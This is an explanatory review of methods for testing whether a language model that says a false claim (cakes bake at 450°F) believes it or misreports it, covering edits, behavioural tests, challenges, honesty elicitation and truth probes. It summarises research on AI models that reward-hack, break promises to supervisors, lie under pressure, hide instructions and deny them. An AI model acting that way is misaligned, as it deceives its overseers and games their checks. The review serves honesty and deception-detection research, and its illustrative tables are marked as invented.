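| Test | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince gains a sibling. Is Prince now that person's sibling? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
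| Compositionality I | Rome moves to France. What is the capital of Rome's country? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Compositionality II | Which country is the Colosseum's city in? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | Which country is the Eternal City in? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Preservation | Does Prince still have his other siblings? | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Relation specificity | Does the Tiber still run through Rome? | 60% | 50% | 22% |

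The first three rows test whether the model draws conclusions from the edit. The other three test whether the edit applies to the same subject under another name and leaves other facts alone. AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues used on the cake claim, scores perfectly when the question uses another name for the subject, but only 21% on logical generalization. This fits its poor results on practical tasks. All three methods score exactly zero in the third row, and since they differ so much elsewhere, the test questions or the scoring may be partly responsible.

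Other work found the same gap. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that direct edits typically succeed over 90% of the time, but that the success rate for ripple effects, the changes to related facts that should follow from an edit, rarely exceeds 50% even on the simplest task in RippleEdits. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance generally falls as the number of reasoning steps grows.

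The 2024 study of messy ripple effects also suggests why an edit spreads to some facts and not others. For each of two related facts, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the weights to make that fact more probable. The more closely the two gradients match, the more likely an edit to one fact is to change the other. On this account, an edit spreads to facts that the model stores in a similar way, which need not be the facts that follow logically. An edit can also spread too far. After one edit whose new answer was Syria, models tended to answer "Syria" even when the question was about a language. A tester who checked only whether related answers had changed might mistake this for reasoning.

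Document training can also spread a change too far. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the smaller Llama 3 model, the one that extended the change to related claims, also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger model's control beliefs were more stable.

*ChainEdit* (2025) tries to repair missing ripple effects. In its example, an editor changes Alice's father to Carol, but the model still names Rose as Alice's mother. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, asks the model for Carol's spouse, and gets Mary. It then edits both facts into the model together. This makes the model's answers more consistent, but the question about Alice's mother no longer tests whether the model uses the new fact about her father, because the model doesn't have to infer the answer. The same problem can arise by accident if graders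 reward both "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cake ovens need heavy-duty gloves".

A failed ripple test is weak evidence of misreporting, because models don't derive everything they know. Pre-training probably taught the model directly that the Colosseum is in Italy, and it can still recall this even if it now believes that Rome is in France. Similarly, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F might still write 350°F in oven code because it has seen so many recipes with that number. The tester needs to know how often the model applies other recently learned facts, including true ones, before treating a failure as strong evidence of misreporting.

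### Beliefs that stay out of behaviour

Training on documents can change what a model says about a topic without changing what it does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the models' sentiment on directly related questions but not on tangential ones, and did not shift their behaviour in downstream tasks. The study also trained models on political conversations, which did affect a downstream task.

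The ICML experiments measured something different from those of Slocum and colleagues, whose document-trained models used many implanted facts in practical work. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict. A model writing an oven controller has to put in a temperature, but a more negative view of factory farming changes how a model does a task only if the model also gives that view enough weight to act on it. The ICML result is a good reason not to assume that a change in direct answers will change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that documents can't change factual beliefs.

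The format of the training data may matter too. Falsehoods that graders endorse usually come as answers to questions, and *From Style to Facts*, a large study of fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that knowledge generalizes much better from question-and-answer data than from articles. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations implanted facts as well as documents did, but only when they trained the model on the user's words as well as the assistant's. The standard practice of training only on the assistant's replies worked less well. Neither experiment used graders, so it remains unclear how much a wrong temperature that graders approved would affect the model's other work.

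Even a model that uses an implanted claim in its work may not learn from it as a believer would. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread if the training prompt says that the hacking is acceptable. It therefore shouldn't spread in a model that already believed hacking was acceptable either.

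Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The trained model expressed this view much more often than the original, including in practical tasks and causal questions adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They then rewarded it for hacking 103 coding problems. On a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, the runs that ended in hacking scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without first reading the documents. The documents apparently increased misaligned behaviour, while a prompt permitting hacking prevented it in the same environment.

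A second experiment worked as intended. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents stating that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After learning to hack, the trained model gave more answers based on consequences. They conclude that training on documents can add a new association that shapes later learning, but has trouble overriding an existing one. The cake claim is the harder case because it has to replace an existing association with 350°F. However, they studied one model and a belief about what is acceptable, which may behave differently from a belief about oven temperature.

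A belief can also fail to affect behaviour because the model has no goal that makes the belief relevant. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims about what its grader rewards. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, the other that it rewards honesty. Each then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

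They ran this on two checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model came to care more about the grader's preferences during training. If so, a model can hold a belief that has little effect on its behavior because it doesn't much care about the subject. The early checkpoint may also have absorbed the documents less well. The cake model is therefore best tested on tasks in which it clearly wants the cake to turn out well.

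### The objection from simulated belief

To write oven code as a believer would, a model has to work out what follows *if* cakes bake at 450°F, but it doesn't have to accept that they do. A novelist can work out what a character who believes in ghosts would do at midnight, and a capable language model can do much the same for a character who bakes at 450°F. A model could pass every test of use described so far by simulating a believer in this way. The prompted models show that this can happen in practice, and the problem probably gets worse as models improve, because better reasoning makes for a better simulation. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that their own behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a fact from one that has learned to follow it.

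Learned misreporting could produce the same pattern. If graders rewarded 450°F across enough recipes, menus and cooking plans, the model may have learned a general policy of applying their mistake in its work.

The best way to tell pretence from belief is to set a task that succeeds only if the model acts on the true claim. In most tests of use, acting on the false claim has no consequences. In the smart-oven test, the judge only compares the model's code with two descriptions, so a pretending model loses nothing by writing 450°F. If the task succeeded only with the true temperature, a misreporting model would have a reason to use it. A model that sincerely believes 450°F is correct would have no such reason, since it expects 450°F to work.

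Slocum and colleagues tried a version of this in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. Their pretending model, an untrained one told to act as if a false fact were true, followed the false fact much less than the document-trained model did when the fact was subtle or was an invented event from before the end of its training data. This is good evidence that the document-trained models weren't pretending in the way the prompted one was. But the difference was clear only for those two kinds of false fact, and the cake claim is neither. In the bleach experiment, the prospect of harm didn't separate the fine-tuned model from the pretending ones at all.

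The penalty for acting on the cake claim could simply be a ruined cake. The model controls a simulated oven and must choose a temperature and baking time for a plain sponge in a standard tin. It succeeds if the centre sets before the outside burns. The simulator uses realistic heat transfer, and the instructions never mention the usual temperature, the earlier graders or the possibility of a false belief. The model gets one attempt and no test bake, because even a model that sincerely believes the claim could learn from a burnt cake.

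A model with a revised belief should choose about 450°F and fail. A misreporting model that is trying to succeed should choose about 350°F, then say 450°F again when asked a question like those in training. That combination would be strong evidence of misreporting, unless the model writes 350°F merely out of habit. To check for habit, the tester could teach the model a true but unfamiliar baking fact in the same way as the false one, and see whether it uses that fact in the baking task.

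The tester also has to check that failure matters to the model. One way is to take a model that hasn't been fine-tuned and tell it to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F. If it sets the oven to 450°F and burns the cake, the stakes are too low to make a model drop a pretence, and the same choice by the fine-tuned model would prove little. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model that success in anything to do with cakes means matching the graders, in which case it wouldn't treat a burnt cake as a failure. The tester could then make the wrong temperature harm something the graders never scored, such as a customer's safety or a fixed budget for replacing ovens.

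No published experiment appears to have run this test on a cake model. The harm scenarios come closest, but they involved facts that researchers had implanted with documents. No one seems to have given a high-stakes task to a model that learned a falsehood because graders approved of it.

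## Does the claim survive challenge and appeals for honesty?

A misreporting model can write oven code for 450°F without having to evaluate whether that temperature is right. A challenge raises that question directly, and the model may respond by returning to 350°F. But models also back down, or refuse to, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

### Four kinds of challenge

The simplest challenge Slocum and colleagues used is a system prompt that warns the model of a falsehood in its recent fine-tuning and asks what it actually believes. This permits a misreporting model to drop the trained answer. The prompt doesn't identify the false answer, so the model has to work out which one it is.

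In another challenge, the tester shows the model an answer that asserts 450°F, says that a different model with some false beliefs wrote it, and asks what is false and what the correct answer is. The model can then reject the claim without contradicting itself. When Slocum and colleagues instead told the model that it had written the text itself, the model was somewhat less likely to give up the claim. A model can therefore seem convinced of a claim partly because it avoids contradicting what it said earlier.

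In a debate, a second model spends four turns pointing out contradictions, to expose a claim that the trained model has memorised with nothing to support it. A model that knows only "450°F" will struggle to explain why the outside of the cake doesn't burn before the centre sets.

In debate transcripts about the Kansas abortion vote, the model trained on synthetic documents met each objection with more detail from the invented story, such as high turnout in rural counties. A model that had only read the false fact in its prompt defended it at first, then apologised and called its own account problematic, but never gave the real result. Its opponent never stated the result either, and mostly argued that parts of the story didn't fit together well. When the researchers asked a prompted model to find the error in a text, it correctly answered that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. A tester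 should therefore record whether a model that backs down states the truth or only becomes vague, because vagueness doesn't show that it still knows the truth.

The remaining challenge is to let the model reason at length, with no opponent pushing it towards an answer. This reasoning might reveal that 450°F conflicts with other facts the model has learned, such as how quickly sugar browns.

### Which claims survived

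Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their claims. The warning only slightly lowered their agreement with the implanted facts, and in debates they often tried to persuade their opponent. Prompted models, which had done about as well on the tests of use, agreed much less after the warning and often abandoned the claim in debate. The AlphaEdit edits also failed under pressure, though they hadn't worked well before it. When warned, the edited Kansas model replied that it wasn't bound by any fine-tuning and gave the true result.

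Plausibility also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues asked the document-trained models to find the error in a text, the models usually missed it unless the implanted fact was egregious, like the 450°F cake claim. We therefore can't infer much from the strong results for invented news events about how firmly a model would maintain the cake claim.

The researchers also told the models that some of their recent answers had supported a false belief, and then that someone had fine-tuned them to believe it. This lowered agreement with the belief slightly in the document-trained models and much more in the prompted models. Giving a document-trained model an article about synthetic document fine-tuning made no difference. When the researchers pointed to outside facts that contradicted the claim, the models often replied that the matter needed a nuanced understanding, and maintained the claim.

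Asking a model to name the false thing it has learned is a weak test of whether it disbelieves an implanted fact. Models trained without the marker and the ordinary web pages sometimes named the implanted fact when Slocum and colleagues asked this, but they named it about as often when asked which *true* thing they had recently learned. The answer therefore shows that the topic was prominent in the model, not that the model regarded the claim as false.

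### Does more reasoning help?

To test whether reasoning would lead a model to reject an implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers. They implanted six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and pre-cut-off classes, and varied the amount of reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forced an exact length by cutting the reasoning short or stopping the model from ending it. In every case they asked the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

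None of this consistently reduced agreement with the implanted facts. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. In one transcript about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. On any given fact, the model reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did reverse, it usually switched from the false claim to the true one on egregious facts, but from the true claim to the false one on plausible facts.

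These results may show that the claims were deeply held. But Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training gives reasoning models little incentive to criticise their own basic beliefs. If so, the model uses the extra tokens to elaborate its first answer, and a shallow claim would survive the test as easily as a deep one. Reversals from true to false were rare, which fits this explanation because it suggests a general tendency to stick with the first answer. The result would be more convincing if the same prompts led Qwen to correct ordinary mistakes that it can recognise.

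### Agreeable models and stubborn ones

A model may give way because training taught it to agree with people. *Avoiding AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that people don't always give true answers the highest ratings. It cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which after one update tried to please users even by making false statements. An agreeable model would drop 450°F after a firm objection, but it might also drop the claim that water freezes at 32°F. Concessions can also be insincere. *The MASK Benchmark* found that most leading models were substantially inclined to lie under pressure.

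In an experiment by Slocum and colleagues, models seem to have adopted whatever a search result supported, regardless of what they had believed before. The researchers placed document-trained models in a fictional agent setting, where a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The models' agreement with the implanted facts fell substantially. The researchers also gave an untrained model a search result supporting the falsehood, and for most kinds of fact, it adopted the falsehood about as readily as the trained models had adopted the truth. The drop in agreement therefore doesn't show on its own that the implanted claims were shallow.

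The opposite confound arises when training teaches a model never to retract a claim. Training text can teach the model to insist on the claim as well as to state it. One of the synthetic conversations that Slocum and colleagues used for training presents 450°F as a "fundamental, non-negotiable technical standard". Graders could have the same effect if they marked down hedged answers. The model might then defend 450°F however long it was challenged, while still believing that 350°F is correct.

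### A corrected defence rate

The *defence rate* is the share of challenges after which the model still asserts the claim. To correct for agreeableness and stubbornness, a tester can compare the rate on the trained claim with two others. One is the rate on matched true claims, which shows how firmly the model defends things it knows. The other is the rate on matched false claims that nobody taught it, which shows how long it will defend something merely because it appears to have said it. The corrected rate is then:

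C = (D_trained − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

A value near 1 means the model defends 450°F about as well as facts it has learned, and a value near 0 means it defends 450°F no better than a falsehood the tester wrote into its answer.

An ordinary model won't assert a falsehood it wasn't taught unless prompted, so the tester has to write the assertion into the conversation as if the model had already made it. For example, the tester might write a first answer for the model that gives 400°F as the baking temperature for meringues, when the usual temperature is about 200°F. The conversations about 450°F and about the true claims should also start with a prewritten answer.

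The following numbers are invented. Each rate comes from 100 challenges.

| Model | Trained claim (450°F) | Matched true claims | Matched untaught falsehoods | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | 5% | 0.92 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 50% | 0.22 |
| C | 95% | 97% | 93% | 0.50 |

Models A and B both defend 450°F 60% of the time, but their rates on other claims change what that result means. Model A gives up true claims 35% of the time, so 60% is close to the best it can do. Model B defends half of the falsehoods it was never taught, and its extra 10 points on the trained claim have a standard error of about 7, so they may be noise. Model C has the highest raw rate but defends almost everything. The gap between its rates for true claims and untaught falsehoods is only 4 points, so its corrected rate of 0.50 is nearly meaningless. The tester should report this gap alongside the corrected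 rate and find a better challenge if the gap is small.

The correction depends on how closely the true claims match the false one. False claims are easier to argue against well, so an opponent that chooses its own arguments will make the true claims look sturdier than they are. Using the same challenge in every conversation, such as "two professional bakers told me otherwise", partly avoids this problem. Well-known facts, such as the freezing point of water, also appear in training far more often than anything taught in fine-tuning. The best true comparison is therefore an unfamiliar but correct baking fact that the same graders taught with the same number of examples. This also helps to detect whether the model resists challenges only on claims the graders approved, which a comparison with ordinary knowledge would miss.

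The tester also needs to avoid supplying the answer. If the opponent argues for 350°F and the model switches to 350°F, it may only be agreeing. Suppose the opponent argues for 300°F instead. A model that just agrees will tend to say 300°F, and one that sticks to its claim will tend to say 450°F. If the model says 350°F, which nobody in the conversation suggested, the answer most likely comes from its old belief.

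### Models that keep a truth and deny it

To measure how much truth an appeal for honesty can recover, researchers need models that know the truth but say something else, and they usually build these models themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets. One family had to avoid a particular word, and another had to follow hidden instructions and deny having them.

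Researchers at Anthropic tested honesty methods in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the work, general honesty training raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%. The models also recognised their own lies well when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

Such figures mean little if the models don't hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to lie or conceal, and for most found only limited evidence of a hidden belief. The models' creators had usually checked that the models made the false statements, but not that they believed otherwise. If an honesty method fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model has no hidden belief to reveal.

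In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had already trained them to censor politically sensitive topics, rather than training a model to lie themselves. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often refuse or state falsehoods but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. These models are probably the closest available example of misreporting learned through ordinary commercial training. The researchers wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 facts as answers, sampled ten responses to each question, and counted a fact as recovered if the responses mentioned it more often than they contradicted it.

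In the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, plain questioning recovered 26% of the facts, and general honesty training recovered 73%. The training examples, such as honest answers despite a system prompt that encouraged deception, didn't cover the censored topics, so the facts must already have been stored in the model. System prompts with instructions to be honest or encyclopedically neutral were less dependable, and their effect differed considerably between the two models.

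Some of the best methods did not change the model's weights. One replaced the usual chat format with an unfinished document in which a "Chinese AI" had refused a question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it. The model continued the document with true information that it normally withheld. Another method began the conversation with 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs on other subjects. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

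The model's judgment of an answer also depended on whether the answer was presented as its own. When Casademunt and colleagues presented a censored model's response as another model's work, it judged the response nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did. When they asked directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. As in the experiments with implanted facts, a tester probably learns more by asking a model to review a claim presented as someone else's than by asking it to confess.

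### Why recovery counts for more than failure

If a model answers truthfully after an appeal for honesty, that is strong evidence of misreporting, because a model is unlikely to produce a specific correct answer it doesn't know. If the appeal fails, the model may believe the falsehood, or the appeal may have been too weak. Even after honesty training, the models in Anthropic's five settings scored only 65%. The censored models may also have been easier than most to get the truth from, because Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. It could be harder to get the truth from a model that misreports every time.

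A made-up example illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose misreporting and belief revision seem equally likely at first, and an honesty method recovers the truth from 65% of misreporting models. Suppose it also produces the true answer in 5% of models whose belief has changed, by luck or by disrupting what they learned. If the cake model returns to 350°F, the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of misreporting. If it sticks to 450°F, the odds are less than 3 to 1 (95 to 35) in favour of belief revision.

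That 5% matters, and it might be too low for the cake claim. A censored model can hardly name the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen Square just by contradicting itself, but a baking model only has to produce one number. A model with a revised belief may also know that many people recommend 350°F, as Qwen did, and offer it when a prompt hints that something is wrong. The tester should use the same prompt with true facts. If the model abandons those too, its return to 350°F is much weaker evidence of misreporting.

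### When honesty training changes the answer

Honesty training adjusts the weights, so it can remove a trained answer instead of revealing what the model was hiding. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in its prompts and to deny having done so. It obeyed 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. They then trained it to admit factual errors. Its confession rate rose to 59%, but it now obeyed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed in response to 28% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

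Training on only 500 examples of generic chat data had much the same effect, and the model again obeyed its hidden instructions just 8% of the time. Basani and colleagues found a similar drop with the honesty data from Anthropic's study. That study had used models of this kind but did not report whether they still followed their hidden instructions after training. Some of its honesty gains may therefore have come from erasing the behaviour that the models were supposed to confess.

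Implanted facts can fade in the same way. In the discussion below their post, Basani describes a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After training on generic chat data, the model showed this belief 29% of the time, down from 77%. One reader suggested that part of the drop came from the unfamiliar style of the chat data. Whatever the cause, a model whose belief about cakes had really changed might also stop saying 450°F after honesty training. A return to 350°F is therefore better evidence of misreporting when it follows a prompt than when it follows more training.

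Further training can make a model more candid even when the training data are false. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own arguments about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. They trained some copies on arguments that reached the right answer and others on arguments that reached the wrong one. Official Chinese framing in answers to the censorship questions fell by about 14 percentage points in both groups. If they had trained copies only on right answers, the drop would have looked like a benefit of training on the truth.

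The new data can also teach the model answers directly. Casademunt and colleagues found that a standard set of chat examples made a censored model more truthful, while the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made it less truthful. A set of honesty examples that happened to include a sponge recipe could teach the cake model 350°F.

A tester who uses honesty training on the cake model should therefore remove anything about baking from the data and give a copy of the model the same amount of ordinary chat training. Both copies should already have learned the unfamiliar true baking fact from the same graders. If honesty training removes both the 450°F answer and the true fact, it is probably erasing whatever the model learned recently. If the honesty-trained model returns to 350°F but keeps the true fact, and the chat-trained copy still says 450°F, the honesty training has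 probably uncovered a belief the model had all along.

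## Do the model's activations agree with what it says?

Honesty prompts and honesty training are meant to get the model to answer truthfully. With a truth probe, a tester instead examines the model's activations, which graders never see. If a misreporting model still works out that cakes bake at 350°F before it answers 450°F, the activations may carry a trace of this, which the tester can look for without the model's cooperation.

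### Fitting a truth probe

The tester fits the probe on statements that the model almost certainly knows to be true or false, about subjects other than the one under test. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short, uncontroversial ones, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To choose which token and layer to take the activations from, they asked Llama 2 13B whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Some of the replacements that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark therefore took activations from the full stop, in the last layer where replacing its activation had this effect.

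With μ⁺ as the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ as that of the false ones, the mass-mean (or difference-of-means) probe has this truth direction θ and gives a new activation x this score p:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

The tester subtracts the overall average from every activation beforehand, so that a score of 0.5 falls midway between the two groups.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this made-up example uses two. Suppose the true statements average (0.5, 0.2) and the false ones average (−0.5, −0.2), so θ is (1, 0.4). If "Cakes bake at 450°F" has the activation (0.6, −0.5), then θ · x is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which the sigmoid function turns into a score of 0.60. If "Cakes bake at 350°F" has the activation (−0.3, −0.25), then θ · x is −0.4 and the score is 0.40, so the probe rates the 450°F statement as more likely to be true.

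Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise a penalty over all the labelled statements:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p = σ(w · x + b)

Here y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so a confident mistake gets the largest penalty. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tries small neural networks and support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from both groups.

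A probe can classify statements well without finding the direction that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark note that if another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to cancel the interference, while the difference of means does not. To compare the two methods, they pushed activations along each probe's direction and checked whether Llama 2 13B began to label false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. When the probes were fitted on statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression only 0.13, although both classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

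The next step is to check the probe on other subjects. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" statements. In the two larger Llama 2 models, these probes correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements, which differ from the comparisons in both subject and sentence structure.

A probe trained on both statements and their negations can't rely on how closely the words are associated. For example, Beijing and China are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. Earlier probes often failed on negated sentences. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that adding some negated statements about companies to the training set didn't make probes reliable on negated statements about science. A probe for the cake model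 should therefore pass a check on negated baking facts before anyone uses it on the temperature.

### Reading the result

Finally, the tester scores the trained claim and the true alternative in sentences that differ only in the temperature. The table gives the usual interpretation of the scores when the model answers 450°F.

| Score for 450°F | Score for 350°F | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
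| High | Low | Belief revision: activations and answer agree |
| Low | High | Learned misreporting: activations and answer disagree |
| High | High | The model holds both answers, or the probe accepts anything familiar about baking |
| Low | Low | The model has no firm view, or the probe doesn't work on this subject |

The rival sentence matters because fine-tuning on thousands of baking answers could raise the probe's score for every sentence about cakes. The tester should also score both sentences in the original model. If the probe didn't favour 350°F before fine-tuning, it can't show that the preference has gone.

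The probe finds whatever numbers best predict the labels, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model is 90% confident. Levinstein and Herrmann explain that the fitting procedure penalises the probe for the probabilities it outputs, but nothing penalises the model for them. The order of the two scores, and how it changed during fine-tuning, is more informative than their values.

### Ordinary probes on implanted facts

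Slocum and colleagues applied their probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. They added each of the two answers in turn to the end of the question and recorded the activation at the last token. They had fitted the probe on similarly formatted questions about unrelated subjects, and it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements.

In models trained on synthetic documents, the probe scored the implanted answer as true and the real one as false for most facts. It did so less often for the most egregious facts, which include the cake claim. The usual interpretation is that most of these models had changed their beliefs.

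But the probe gave similar results for models that had only read the false fact in a system prompt, and those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The prompt may have temporarily changed what the models treated as true, or the probe may partly detect which answer a model is about to give. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false fine-tuning, the probe's support for the implanted facts fell more in the prompted models than in the document-trained ones. Both explanations predict this, because the warning also changes the prompted models' answers.

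If the second explanation is right, the probe is useless on the cake model, which will answer 450°F whether or not it believes that. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) attributes the problem to how researchers fit probes. If the model answers truthfully in every training context, its output always matches the correct answer, so a probe fitted to those labels could learn to track either one.

The format of the statements also affected the result. When Slocum and colleagues scored short chat exchanges instead of multiple-choice answers, the probe gave implanted facts more moderate support, and it often favoured the false version even in the unmodified model. Part of the support in chat format therefore did not come from implanting the facts. They suggest that the probe generalised less well to chat.

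### A stricter probe

An ordinary probe shows that an implanted falsehood resembles known truths in one respect, but it could still differ from them in another. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on 40,000 documents about each. They also picked 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing.

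They then searched layer 15 for one direction that separated true from false statements across all 60 subjects. They fitted each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Unlike the ordinary probe, these probes were trained on implanted falsehoods labelled as false. The probes also had to score implanted truths as true, so they couldn't succeed by scoring everything the model had learned from synthetic documents as false.

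This probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, including those on subjects it wasn't trained on. It failed only on the most plausible ones: all the events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five invented events dated before then. For a claim like 450°F, a thorough search will therefore probably find some difference between the trained answer and ordinary knowledge.

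That difference may reflect traces of where the claim came from rather than disbelief. People can believe a story and still remember reading it yesterday in a newspaper with a distinctive style. If a model keeps similar traces, a probe trained to find any difference will detect them.

Slocum and colleagues found signs of this when they broke down a stricter probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that people can often interpret. Some of the features were ones a truth probe should use, such as one that responded to false statements about geography and history. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and lowered the probe's truth score. Others responded to things being normal or traditional, and raised the score.

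The wording of the synthetic documents may explain the features for normality. These documents use words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, perhaps because a document claiming that bakers use 450°F tends to present this as unexpected. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this wording, in which case it may have detected surprising claims rather than false ones. The feature for hypothetical scenarios suggests disbelief more strongly, since a model that represents 450°F as hypothetical hasn't accepted it as true. But the model may not itself use the features that the probe relies on.

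The implanted truths removed some of these traces. When Slocum and colleagues left those truths out of the fitting data, the probe became better at detecting the invented earlier events, although two still largely passed as true. Without implanted truths to classify correctly, the probe could treat any sign of recent synthetic training as a sign of falsehood.

Training on falsehoods that graders endorsed would leave other traces in the model's activations, such as the style of the graded answers or the kind of question that prompted them. The matched control should therefore be a true but unfamiliar baking fact that the same graders approved in the same format. If a probe separates the 450°F claim from well-known facts but not from this control, it is probably detecting how the model learned the claim.

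If a linear classifier can't separate two groups, that doesn't prove the model represents them identically, because a more complex classifier might still tell them apart. The later events that passed were also the easiest case, since the original model had no true account of them to keep.

### Counting the word "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a readout that needs no labelled statements. It uses a fitted linear map to estimate how the remaining layers would transform an activation from a middle layer, then lists the words that the result most strongly suggests. If a model repeats a claim that it takes to be false, those words may include "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", even if the model never writes them.

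The researchers counted how many of the ten most strongly suggested tokens expressed falsity, using a list of 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones because the middle layers of Qwen3-8B produce tokens in both languages. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

They applied the lens to the model they had trained to accept any fact in a special tag. Its belief rate, the share of responses that acted on a new fact without citing the tag, had risen from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and it reached 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts added roughly the same amount. The larger Qwen3.6-27B mostly cited the tag when it acted on a fact. Training on thousands of facts raised the share of its responses that acted on the fact to about 0.9, but its belief rate never exceeded 0.2.

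The scores below come from the end of the tag, where the model has read the fact but has not yet started to answer.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
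| Trained on many tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The middle two rows are the most useful for the cake problem. A model trained on one false fact stopped producing falsity words for that fact but still produced them for others, so the change was fairly specific to the claim, as it should be if the model revised its belief. A misreporting model should still produce "wrong" or "mistaken" when it reads 450°F, unless it answers by reflex without activating the old belief.

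The scores for the model trained on many facts are harder to interpret, because a low count of falsity words might partly reflect a general loss of scepticism about system prompts. Sutradhar and Roger also placed plainly false statements in the system prompt without the tag, so the models had no instruction to accept them. The average count was 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Lenses refitted on each trained model gave much the same results.

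The model also abandoned false facts when challenged more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. In one set of conversations, the user asked whether a tagged fact was accurate and then disputed the answer twice. The original model maintained the false fact to the end in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. The lens's falsity count for a fact didn't predict how often the trained model defended it (the correlation was 0.03).

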